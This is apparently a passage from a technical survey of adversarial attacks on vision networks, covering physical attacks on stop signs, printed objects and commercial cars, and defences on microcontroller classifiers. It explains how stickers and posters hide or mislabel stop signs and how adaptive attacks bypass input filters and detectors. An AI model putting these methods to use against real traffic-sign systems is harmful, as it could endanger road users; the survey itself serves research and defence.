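| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

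Each row comes from a different random set of 102 pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the large differences are clear. At 16 grey levels, the least-likely-class attack did the most damage on the digital images but the least on the photographed prints, while FGSM was no less effective after photography. At four levels, photography removed almost all of the least-likely-class attack's effect.

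High confidence in the wrong class before photography did not help the iterative attacks survive it either. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the classifier had already mislabeled digitally with a score of at least 0.8. At ε = 16, photography restored the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM pictures, 60.0% of the basic iterative ones and 87.5% of the least-likely-class ones. In the random sets, the shares for the two iterative attacks were lower, at 40.4% and 72.2%. A larger margin had improved transfer when Bernhard and colleagues moved examples between precisions. But a camera changes a picture far more than a change of precision does, and if the margin depends on a fine pattern that the camera removes, the margin is lost too.

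Kurakin and colleagues also held printed pictures in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an app that classifies images on the device. The app recognised an unaltered picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the perturbed versions. They had computed the perturbations without access to the app's network, so the examples fooled a different model even when seen through a camera. They gave no success rate for this demonstration, and the accuracies in the table are for Inception v3.

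### What happens between the paper and the network

A printer reproduces only some colours and shifts others. Lighting changes the brightness, and distance and angle determine how many sensor pixels each part of the object covers. The lens blurs fine detail and the sensor adds noise. The camera's software then smooths, sharpens and often compresses the picture. The device resizes it to the network's input size and rounds every value to one of 256 levels.

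Some of these steps disrupt a perturbation more than others. Kurakin and colleagues applied several of them separately to 1,000 digital pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast restored the correct label for less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and for less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks.

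Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur, however, averages neighbours, so if an attack raises one pixel by eight levels and lowers the next by eight, the two changes cancel, while a change in the same direction across a whole patch survives.

Distance has a similar effect to blur. A sign that is 320 pixels wide in a picture taken from 5 feet away is only 40 pixels wide from 40 feet, so each pixel covers the area that 64 pixels covered at 5 feet. If the attack moves each of those 64 pixels up or down by 16 levels at random, their average typically moves by only 16/√64 = 2 levels. A pattern computed for one distance may therefore almost disappear at another.

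An attacker also can't control the background, which changes as the camera moves. FGSM and PGD normally perturb the whole image, but on a real object only the part of the perturbation on its surface remains.

### Averaging over many views

An attacker can include these changes in the computation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the target class's score for one picture, it simulates many views of the altered object and maximises

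average over views v of [log(score of target class in v) − λ · visible change in v]

The views differ in properties such as distance, rotation, brightness and noise. The constant λ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible changes. At each step, the computer draws a new sample of views, computes the gradient for each one and uses the average to update the perturbation.

Suppose that raising one value on the object's surface changes the target's log score with a slope of 5 in one view and −4 in another. The average slope is 0.5, so raising this value helps little across the two views, although it would be useful in an attack on the first view alone. Another value with a slope of 2 in both views has an average of 2, so the method gives it more weight.

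Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target classes. The network gave the target label for an average of 96.4% of the 1,000 simulated views of each picture. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target class and a baseball with "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints.

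| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. Only two objects were printed, so the gap between simulation and photographs matters less than it might seem, but the baseball shows that a method that works well on average can do much worse on a particular object.

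Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. A physical attack is therefore likely to be visible, so the attacker has to make it look harmless instead of making it too small to notice.

### A stop sign labelled "Speed Limit 45"

To fool a road sign classifier, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, either covered a stop sign with a printed poster that looked like a faded stop sign or put black and white stickers on the sign to resemble graffiti. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they used real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce well.

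The researchers built two classifiers and had full access to both. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, distinguishes 17 kinds of US road sign and has a test accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German road signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and has a test accuracy of 95.7%. The targeted attacks aimed to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" and GTSRB-CNN classify one as "Speed Limit 80".

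| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The rates count only pictures that received the target label, and only where the classifier had labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. A stop sign labelled "keep right" counts as a failed attack, although a car acting on that label would still fail to stop. Each rate from fixed positions comes from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet and up to 60 degrees from straight on, so one picture changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points.

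For the moving test, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car and drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, starting about 250 feet away. They classified every tenth frame of the video. The 84.8% is therefore a share of frames and doesn't directly measure how often a car would drive past the sign without stopping.

Viewing angle hindered the sticker attacks more than distance did. The graffiti stickers tested against LISA-CNN and the abstract stickers tested against GTSRB-CNN failed in a combined eight of 30 fixed views. Seven of those eight views were at an angle, and the other was straight on at 5 feet. Both attacks succeeded in every straight-on view from 10 feet or more.

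In these tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it did in the pictures used to compute the attack. They later repeated the test of the abstract stickers with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The target label then appeared less often, in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

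### Do distance and angle defeat the attack?

In the same month as the sticker paper, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks pose little danger to self-driving cars. They wrote that a perturbation might work from one distance, but an approaching car takes pictures from many. The car could take a majority vote over the frames and still recognise the sign.

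Researchers tested evasion attacks on YOLO, a widely used program that finds objects in a scene. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs by up to 51 grey levels, printed them on office paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign. L-BFGS is the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in their original attack.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
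|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had no clear effect at 1.5 metres. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the test at that distance provides little evidence of how the attack would affect a detector that is working well.

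The same experiments also showed that distance does not always weaken an attack. In a test of 30 signs with perturbations computed for a sign classifier, FGSM reduced the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance and from 30% to 7% at the longer one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attack was stronger at the longer distance because this perturbation was coarser and therefore showed up better from further away. The distance at which a pattern works best therefore need not be the shortest.

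Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO treated altered and unaltered prints alike, except in two frames where it labelled one altered sign a sports ball. They attributed even this exception to low resolution and YOLO's ordinary errors.

All three attacks had been computed for a single view, so they predictably failed when the view changed. Averaging over views addresses this weakness, and the stickers tested against LISA-CNN worked from 5 to 40 feet. A majority vote across frames wouldn't have stopped them, because 84.8% of the frames were classified as "Speed Limit 45".

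### A cropped sign and a sign in a scene

Lu and colleagues' second, stronger objection was that a car needs a detector, which searches a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects in it and labels each box. A classifier such as LISA-CNN only returns one label for a picture already cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

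Lu and colleagues argue that close cropping made the attack look more robust than it was. The classifiers take images of 32 by 32 pixels. A sign cropped exactly and stretched to that size fills the image in much the same way whether it was photographed from 10 feet or 40, so most of the effect of distance and angle is removed before the network receives the image.

A detector places its boxes much less precisely. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass, because the overlap is then 2/3 of a box and the total area is 4/3. A perturbation has to work despite such shifts. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings, such as the pole and the road, which a close crop removes.

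These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to attack, but the experiment is weak evidence that they are. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their signs for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the signs could have failed on YOLO just because they did not transfer to a different network. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that worked on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

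That changed about two months later, in December 2017, when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues announced stickers that fool YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). The same month, three of the four objectors claimed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) to have made the first adversarial examples against detectors.

The full reply, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), describes an attack on YOLO v2, which divides a scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. The detector reports a stop sign if the stop-sign probability for any box is high enough. To make the sign disappear, the attack lowers the highest of these probabilities below the detection threshold. It also averages over simulated changes in the sign's size, position and perspective,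 which addresses the objection about imprecise boxes.

The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector failed to recognise the altered stop sign. The attack was computed on YOLO v2 and transferred to Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Change to the sign | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |

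The reply refutes the claim that physical attacks on detectors don't work. Its attacks hide the stop sign, which is an untargeted goal, so they don't show that an attacker can make a detector classify the sign as a chosen speed-limit sign. Success rates fall outdoors, most of all for the detector the attack was not computed for. The tests reached only about 30 feet, and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work.

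### Signs tested on commercial cars

A car on the market is harder to attack because the attacker usually lacks the network's weights, and software between the network and the dashboard decides which signs to display. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The attack used altered speed-limit signs, computed without access to the system's internals, and reportedly fooled the car consistently under real driving conditions.

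*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of these systems, but this did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

Research papers often calculate these rates from single frames, whereas a driver gets one result for each sign, which may explain part of the shortfall. The tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so they don't show how these cars would respond to a stop sign altered to look like a speed limit sign. Researchers also continue to develop new attacks, such as the one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), so passing a test of older ones doesn't establish that a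 car is safe.

One likely reason for the low success rates is that commercial systems commonly store a sign's position once they have recognised it. If the camera later loses the sign, the car still treats it as present until the car has passed it. An attack that hides the sign in most frames can therefore fail, because a single recognition may be enough.

Suppose a car classifies 30 frames on its way to a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign in 72.5% of them, the outdoor rate of the poster against YOLO v2. If the frames were independent, the result would depend almost entirely on how the car combines them:

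- With a majority vote, the attack would hide the sign on more than 99% of approaches.
- With a memory that needs only one recognition, it would have to succeed in all 30 frames, which happens about once in 15,000 approaches.

If frames were independent, even an attack that hid the sign in 99% of them would keep it out of the car's memory on only 74% of approaches. An attacker's true chances would be better, because neighbouring frames look alike and a detector's failures tend to come in runs. A car may also require several recognitions before it stores a sign. Still, a success rate per frame can't predict what the car will do, so "Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition" proposes new metrics that take the memory into account.

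The same memory could help an attacker make the car recognise a sign that isn't there. Eykholt and colleagues report early results for stickers that make a detector find nonexistent stop signs. Such stickers would have to work in most frames to fool a car that uses a majority vote, but one frame could be enough if the car stores a sign after a single recognition.

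## Retraining and input filtering on microcontroller networks

A manufacturer cannot control what people put in front of a camera, but it can train the network differently or clean each picture before the network classifies it. Costa and Pinto tested six such defences on their three microcontroller networks. Four of them change the training:

- PGD adversarial training computes PGD examples on the network while it learns and trains it to label them correctly.
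- Ensemble adversarial training adds examples computed on other classifiers, which takes less computation and is meant to protect against transfer.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training also uses PGD examples, but its loss measures how far the network's internal representation of an attacked picture lies from that of the original.
- Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class scores of a first one instead of on plain labels.

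The other two, feature squeezing and Pixel Defend, filter the input. A defence counted as successful if accuracy under attack stayed within 20 percentage points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. For the 8-bit networks, this meant accuracy under attack of at least 67.5% on CIFAR-10, 71% on Visual Wake Words and 77% on the coffee pictures.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the most damage that ε allows:

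min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value of δ exceeds ε in size

For each training picture x with correct class y, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss J most, which approximates the maximum inside the brackets. The training algorithm then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. PGD has to search again in the next round because the weights have changed.

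The made-up classifier with 784 weights shows how adversarial training changes what the network learns. For a linear classifier, the worst permitted perturbation reduces the gap between the logits by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum was 7.84, so at ε = 0.3 a gap of 2.0 fell to −0.35. Suppose another set of weights gives the same picture a gap of only 1.5, but its absolute weights add up to 4.0. Its worst gap is 1.5 − 0.3 × 4.0 = 0.3, so the label stays correct. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the clean picture, which is lower for the first set (0.13 against 0.20), while adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack, which is lower for the second (0.55 against 0.88). The more robust classifier is less confident on the unaltered picture, and on a harder picture it could give the wrong label even without an attack.

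Adversarial training adds work only on the server. With seven PGD steps per image, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The retrained network has the same layers and number of weights as before, so it needs no more memory, time or energy on the device.

Costa and Pinto could not retrain the integer networks directly, because TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers provides no exact gradient. They retrained the full-precision networks and then converted them to 16 and 8 bits.

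### The price on unaltered pictures

At full precision, PGD adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.30% to 82.17% on CIFAR-10, from 91.30% to 78.72% on Visual Wake Words, and from 97.00% to 95.87% on the coffee pictures. Converting the retrained networks to 8 bits lowered clean accuracy by at most another 0.4 percentage points. The table gives the clean accuracy of the 8-bit networks.

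| Task | Undefended | PGD adversarial | Sinkhorn | Ensemble | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Visual Wake Words | 91.0% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 74.8% | 82.9% |
| Coffee plants | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 97.4% | 95.0% |

Retraining seriously reduced accuracy on unattacked images in Visual Wake Words. The full-precision network's error rate rose from 8.7% to 21.3%, so a person detector would be wrong about two and a half times as often. All four kinds of retraining lowered accuracy on this task by at least eight percentage points, and ensemble training, which uses the least demanding examples, lowered it the most. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the networks were retrained rather than from robustness itself.

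### Which attacks the retrained networks withstood

This table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks under attack. For the first three attacks, Costa and Pinto computed the adversarial examples on the full-precision version of each network and transferred them to the 8-bit version. They ran the other four attacks directly on the 8-bit network.

| Attack | Undefended | Distillation | PGD adversarial |
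|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 75.8% | 43.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 5.6% | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Square, L2 | 67.8% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Square, L∞ | 82.3% | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |

Under the 20-point rule, the undefended network withstands three of the seven attacks. The three tasks give 19 combinations of task and attack, because the two label-only attacks do not work on Visual Wake Words. The undefended 8-bit networks withstand the attack in five of these combinations, the adversarially trained networks in seven, and the distilled networks in ten. Distillation is almost certainly not the best defence, even though it has the highest count.

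One problem is that the rule treats all attacks alike. AutoAttack limits the size of the perturbation, so higher accuracy under it suggests a more robust network. DeepFool has no such limit and enlarges the perturbation until the label changes. Against a more robust network it produces larger perturbations, which survive rounding to 8 bits better. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under transferred DeepFool examples from 78.4% to 43.4%, but the perturbations had become five times as large. For attacks without a limit, perturbation size is the better measure. The next table gives the average L2 size on the full-precision CIFAR-10 networks, where rounding does not affect the results.

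| Attack | Undefended | Distillation | PGD adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Boundary | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 1.94 | 1.29 |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images. Three different kinds of attack had to change the images 2.5 to 5 times as much, and AutoAttack, which caps the size of the change, did far less damage. Adversarial training also helped on the other tasks. On Visual Wake Words, the average change DeepFool needed rose from 0.22 to 2.80, and to 2.88 with Sinkhorn training.

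Distillation hardly moved the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack found it at a distance of 0.19, the same as before distillation. GeoDA needed larger perturbations, but the Boundary Attack shows that smaller ones exist, so GeoDA must have searched less well. The attacks' results differed even more on the coffee pictures. The distilled 8-bit network kept 91.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 9.5% for the undefended one, but Carlini and Wagner's attack cut its accuracy to 5.0% with perturbations of nearly the same size as before.

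Gradient masking is the likely reason. During distillation, training divides the logits by a number called the temperature, for example 50. The deployed network skips this division, so a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 100 and the correct class's score rounds to exactly 1. Attacks that rely on the scores then have no usable gradient. One part of AutoAttack uses ratios of logits, which should be immune to this, but it may have received the rounded scores instead of the logits. The Boundary Attack needs only labels and was not affected at full precision. Defensive distillation's failure here is unsurprising, since Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016.

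Ensemble adversarial training gave almost no protection against AutoAttack, the strongest transfer attack. The 8-bit networks trained this way were 8.2%, 2.3% and 10.4% accurate on the three tasks under this attack, within one or two percentage points of the undefended networks.

Some of the accuracies are also implausibly high. The adversarially trained 8-bit Visual Wake Words network labelled 78.5% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 88.0% of those attacked with Square L∞. All the results for direct attacks on networks with PGD adversarial training are multiples of half a percent, which suggests tests with 200 pictures. Chance alone would move such a result by about three points, but the difference here is nine and a half. The 200 pictures were probably easier than average, in which case the figures for this task overstate the defence's effectiveness by several points.

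### One grey level and eight

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's 73.2% accuracy under AutoAttack was measured with changes capped at 0.004, or one grey level. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, ranks its CIFAR-10 entries by accuracy under AutoAttack with a cap of ε = 8/255, which is eight times as large. The 73.2% is therefore not comparable with RobustBench scores, even though both come from the same attack on the same images.

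The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack suggest that the microcontroller network would keep little of its accuracy at the larger cap of eight grey levels. The attack reduced the full-precision version to 2.0% accuracy with perturbations whose average L2 size was 0.66, or about three grey levels per value if spread evenly over 3,072 values. Some values will have changed by more than that, but the larger cap would probably allow most of these perturbations.

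Large networks can do better, but they do not fit on a microcontroller. The adversarially trained ResNet50 in the DIVA experiment kept 22.63% accuracy on ImageNet photographs under PGD at eight grey levels, a modest result on a much harder task than CIFAR-10. A ResNet50 takes about 98 MB at full precision and would need roughly 24 MB at 8 bits. The Nucleo board described at the beginning has 512 kB of flash memory for the program and the weights together, so even a network a tenth the size of ResNet50 would not fit.

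### Cleaning the picture first

Feature squeezing removes detail that an attacker could use. It reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture, making each pixel more like its neighbours. The classifier then scores both the original and the squeezed version. If the scores differ by too much, the defence flags the picture as adversarial.

The comparison uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. Suppose the original picture gets scores of 0.10 for "cat", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.10 for "bird", and the squeezed picture gets 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The distance is 0.56 + 0.56 + 0 = 1.12, out of a possible 2. A clean photograph of a cat should get similar scores both times, so its distance should be well below the threshold.

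Reducing the number of colour levels can remove a small change or enlarge it, as the rounding inside an 8-bit network can. With 16 levels instead of 256, a change in a pixel's value from 120 to 124 disappears, but one from 127 to 128 grows to 17 grey levels. Smoothing is more dependable against fine patterns because it averages them out, as a camera's blur does.

PixelDefend tries to reconstruct the picture as it was before the attack. It uses a second network, PixelCNN, trained on the classifier's training pictures to predict each pixel's likely values from the pixels before it. An adversarial pattern makes a picture less probable under PixelCNN, so PixelDefend moves the pixel values back towards more probable ones and passes the result to the classifier.

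According to Costa and Pinto, both filters performed impressively against small perturbations but worse as the perturbations grew. They were better than retraining against small, fine-grained changes. This fits the earlier transfer results. DeepFool leaves its images so close to the decision boundary that rounding to 8 bits alone was enough to correct the classification of most of them on CIFAR-10, and a filter changes an image more than rounding does. A larger perturbation leaves the image further inside the wrong region, so removing part of the perturbation may not be enough to correct the classification.

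The two filters differ greatly in the resources they need. Feature squeezing needs no extra weights, but it runs the classifier twice, which doubles the classifier's time and energy for each picture. The device also has to hold a second copy of the picture, which takes 3 kB for CIFAR-10 and 28 kB for Visual Wake Words. One coffee picture takes 151 kB, so a board with 160 kB of working memory has no room for another. Costa and Pinto add that a signal processor or a floating-point unit on the chip makes input filters more practical.

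Pixel Defend is impractical on these devices. Costa and Pinto could evaluate it only on CIFAR-10, because its PixelCNN network grows with picture size and exceeded their hardware's capacity. PixelCNN also processes a picture one value at a time, and it is a far heavier network than the classifiers in the surrogate experiment. Even if it took only a quarter of a second per value, the time one classification takes on the slowest Nucleo board in that experiment, a small picture of 3,072 values would take more than 12 minutes.

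### When the attacker knows about the filter

Costa and Pinto tested the filters only on examples computed against the undefended networks, so the good results show only that the filters stop an attacker who doesn't account for them. Costa and Pinto did not compute new examples against the filter and classifier together because such filters are known to cause gradient masking, which gives a false sense of security, but that is a reason to use a better attack rather than omit the test.

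An adaptive attack treats the filter as the first layer of the network. Smoothing is differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through it. PGD will then tend to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, because averaging removes other changes. Reducing the number of colour levels has no useful gradient, but an attacker can use the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. Bernhard and colleagues used this estimator with 2-bit networks. It should work for any filter whose output looks much like its input, as Pixel Defend's is designed to.

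To evade the detection step in feature squeezing, an attacker needs an image that gets the same wrong label with and without squeezing. The attacker can search for one by minimizing the sum of the two losses. DIVA also attacks two classifiers at once, but it makes them disagree.

Some defences randomly change the network or the input for each picture so that an attacker never sees the same gradient twice. This does not solve the problem either, because the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, just as attacks on printed objects average over many views. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers inverted such defences or averaged out their randomness.

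Filters against fine patterns may also miss coarse ones. Adversarial patches strongly change a small area of the picture, much like stickers on a stop sign. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique report that quantization weakens attacks spread over individual pixels but offers only limited protection against patches, which transfer well between networks of different precision. They say existing defences either fail to address this or suit only one precision, so they propose TriQDef, a defence designed for quantized networks. Smoothing would probably not help much, because the pixels inside a patch already resemble their neighbours.

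### Ternary weights and smaller slopes

The retrained networks were made robust first and quantized afterwards. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the two in training. Its network uses ternary quantization, which limits each weight to one of three values (negative, zero or positive). The network occupies 410 kB, so it would fit into 512 kB of flash memory with about 100 kB left for the program.

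Forcing all weights to three values at once would damage the network, so the method quantizes them gradually. In each round of training, it quantizes a random selection of weights, favoring those with small rounding errors, and leaves the rest at full precision so they can adjust to compensate for the errors. The quantized share grows and may eventually include the whole network.

The defence itself is called Jacobian regularization. The Jacobian J is the table of all slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network it has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. Training then minimises

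loss + λ · (sum of the squares of all entries of J)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Smaller slopes mean that a given change to the picture moves the logits less, so an attacker has to go further to reach the boundary. The made-up classifier had a lead of 2.0 that shrank by at most 0.28 per unit of distance, which put the boundary 7.14 away. If training halved the slopes and kept the lead, the boundary would be 14.3 away. But simply halving all the weights would halve the lead too and gain nothing. The ordinary loss is there to prevent this, because it rewards a large lead.

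Calculating the whole Jacobian for every picture takes a lot of computation. A less demanding version works layer by layer and uses one randomly chosen picture. Zakariyya and colleagues claim to prove that QKeras, the software they used for training, applies this version automatically. They argue that training passes the Jacobian of each layer backwards through the network. But backpropagation does this in every network it trains, including all the vulnerable ones in the earlier sections, and it computes slopes without penalising large ones. Their other explanation is more plausible. QKeras adds the rounding errors to the outputs of each layer during training, and a network that has learned to tolerate this noise may also tolerate some other small changes.

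Zakariyya and colleagues tested their network on CIFAR-10 and a set of spoken commands. They used three gradient-based attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack) and three that don't need gradients (the Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and ZOO). On average, their network did better than Quanos, an earlier quantized model, under the gradient-based attacks, and better than one of the MLPerf Tiny benchmark networks under the other three.

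A ternary network could come out ahead on an average over these attacks without being any harder to fool. ZOO and the Square Attack both failed against ordinary 8-bit networks because rounding hid the effect of small image changes on the scores, and weights limited to three values are much coarser than 8-bit ones. Examples transferred from a full-precision copy would be a better test because they do not depend on the ternary network's scores.

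### A detector of 12 kB

A device can reject an attacked picture instead of trying to label it correctly. Most detectors that do this are attached to the classifier and need its intermediate results, which makes them large. In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) built a separate detector of about 12 kB for cameras that send their pictures to a classifier in the cloud. A detector this small would also fit beside a classifier on a microcontroller.

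The detector has a few layers and computes the average absolute value of each layer's outputs. Moitra and colleagues call this average the energy, but it is unrelated to electrical energy. They trained the layers one after another to give a low energy for normal pictures and a high one for adversarial examples. The gradients for these examples came from a network unrelated to the detector.

Most pictures do not need to go through every layer of the detector. After training, Moitra and colleagues measured the energies of a sample of normal pictures and set two limits for each layer except the last. In their three-layer example, 62% of the normal pictures fall below the lower limit and 97% fall below the upper one. The detector classifies a picture below the lower limit as normal and one above the upper limit as adversarial, then stops. Only pictures in between go on to the next layer. The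 last layer has a single limit, which 92% of the normal pictures fall below. Stopping early cut the detector's electricity use by 66%.

With these limits, the first layer rejects 3% of normal pictures and passes 35% to the second. If the layers were independent, the second would reject another 1% of the total and the third about the same, so the detector would reject roughly 5% of normal pictures. At 30 pictures a second, a camera would raise 90 false alarms a minute. That may be harmless if the device can wait for the next frame, but it is a nuisance if every alarm needs attention.

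The main results use the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher energy than a random normal picture. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 for gradient attacks but only above 0.7 for a second group, which included the Square Attack and AutoAttack. Moitra and colleagues also report that the detector stopped all adversarial pictures from reaching the cloud. At an AUC of 0.7, it could do that only by also refusing at least 30% of the normal pictures, so the claim can hold in practice only for attacks with a much higher AUC.

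In simulations of a custom chip, the detector used one twenty-fifth as much energy as earlier detectors. Running the detector on the device instead of in the cloud improved the efficiency of the whole system more than 166-fold, mainly because the device no longer transmitted adversarial images. A camera that is never attacked would not get this saving.

RobustEdge has the same weakness as the filters. An attacker who extracts the 12 kB detector from a device can compute its gradient and add its energy to the loss, so that the perturbation changes the label while keeping the energy low. The white-box attacks in the paper are weaker because they use the network that supplied the detector's training examples and don't attack the detector itself.

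### A different boundary on every device

Every unit of a product usually runs the same network, so an attacker who extracts the model from one phone can prepare adversarial examples for all the others. Zhang and colleagues call this a cross-node attack. Their defence, BMO (boundary-aware model obfuscation), gives each device slightly different weights, which is meant to make an example computed on one device fail on the others.

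BMO treats each row of a layer's weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. It adds random noise to only the largest entries of the direction, such as the top 10%, then scales the row back to its original length. For example, a row with weights 3 and 4 has a length of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). If the noise lowers the larger entry by 0.1, the direction becomes (0.6, 0.7), and scaling this back to a length of 5 gives new weights of 3.25 and 3.80.

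The manufacturer adds the noise once per device, without retraining, and the altered network runs at the same speed as the original. Zhang and colleagues reason that the lengths of the weight vectors determine how the network classifies ordinary pictures, while their directions shape the curves of its decision boundary. The division cannot be that strict, because a linear classifier's boundary has no curves, and turning its weight vectors tilts the boundary. Still, the noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 1.08 points.

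Zhang and colleagues tested BMO with four kinds of attack on four networks commonly used on devices. It stopped an average of 68.68% of the cross-node attacks, compared with 22.32% for the best competing defence. When the networks were compressed, for example by quantization, BMO's rate fell to 59.63%.

These rates depend on how far past the boundary the adversarial examples lie. Examples farther past it survived the move from full precision to 8 bits much better than DeepFool's did, and they should also better survive a randomly shifted boundary. An attacker can try to produce such examples by computing one perturbation that works on several devices at once.

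An attacker with enough devices could also remove most of the noise. The noise is random and independent on each device, so averaging the weights of 100 copies would shrink it to about a tenth and come close to the original network. Zhang and colleagues account for this by considering a strong attacker who knows the original model's decision boundaries. Adversarial examples computed on the original are a harder test for BMO than those computed on another device's copy, because the target then differs from the attacker's network only by its own noise, rather than by the noise in both networks.

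BMO also does not make any single device harder to fool. An attacker who holds a doorbell can still query it, copy its weights and compute examples that fool it. The defence only limits how many other devices those examples fool. This requires the manufacturer to produce and install a separate model file for every unit, whereas app stores normally deliver the same file to everyone. Two units may also label the same unaltered picture differently.
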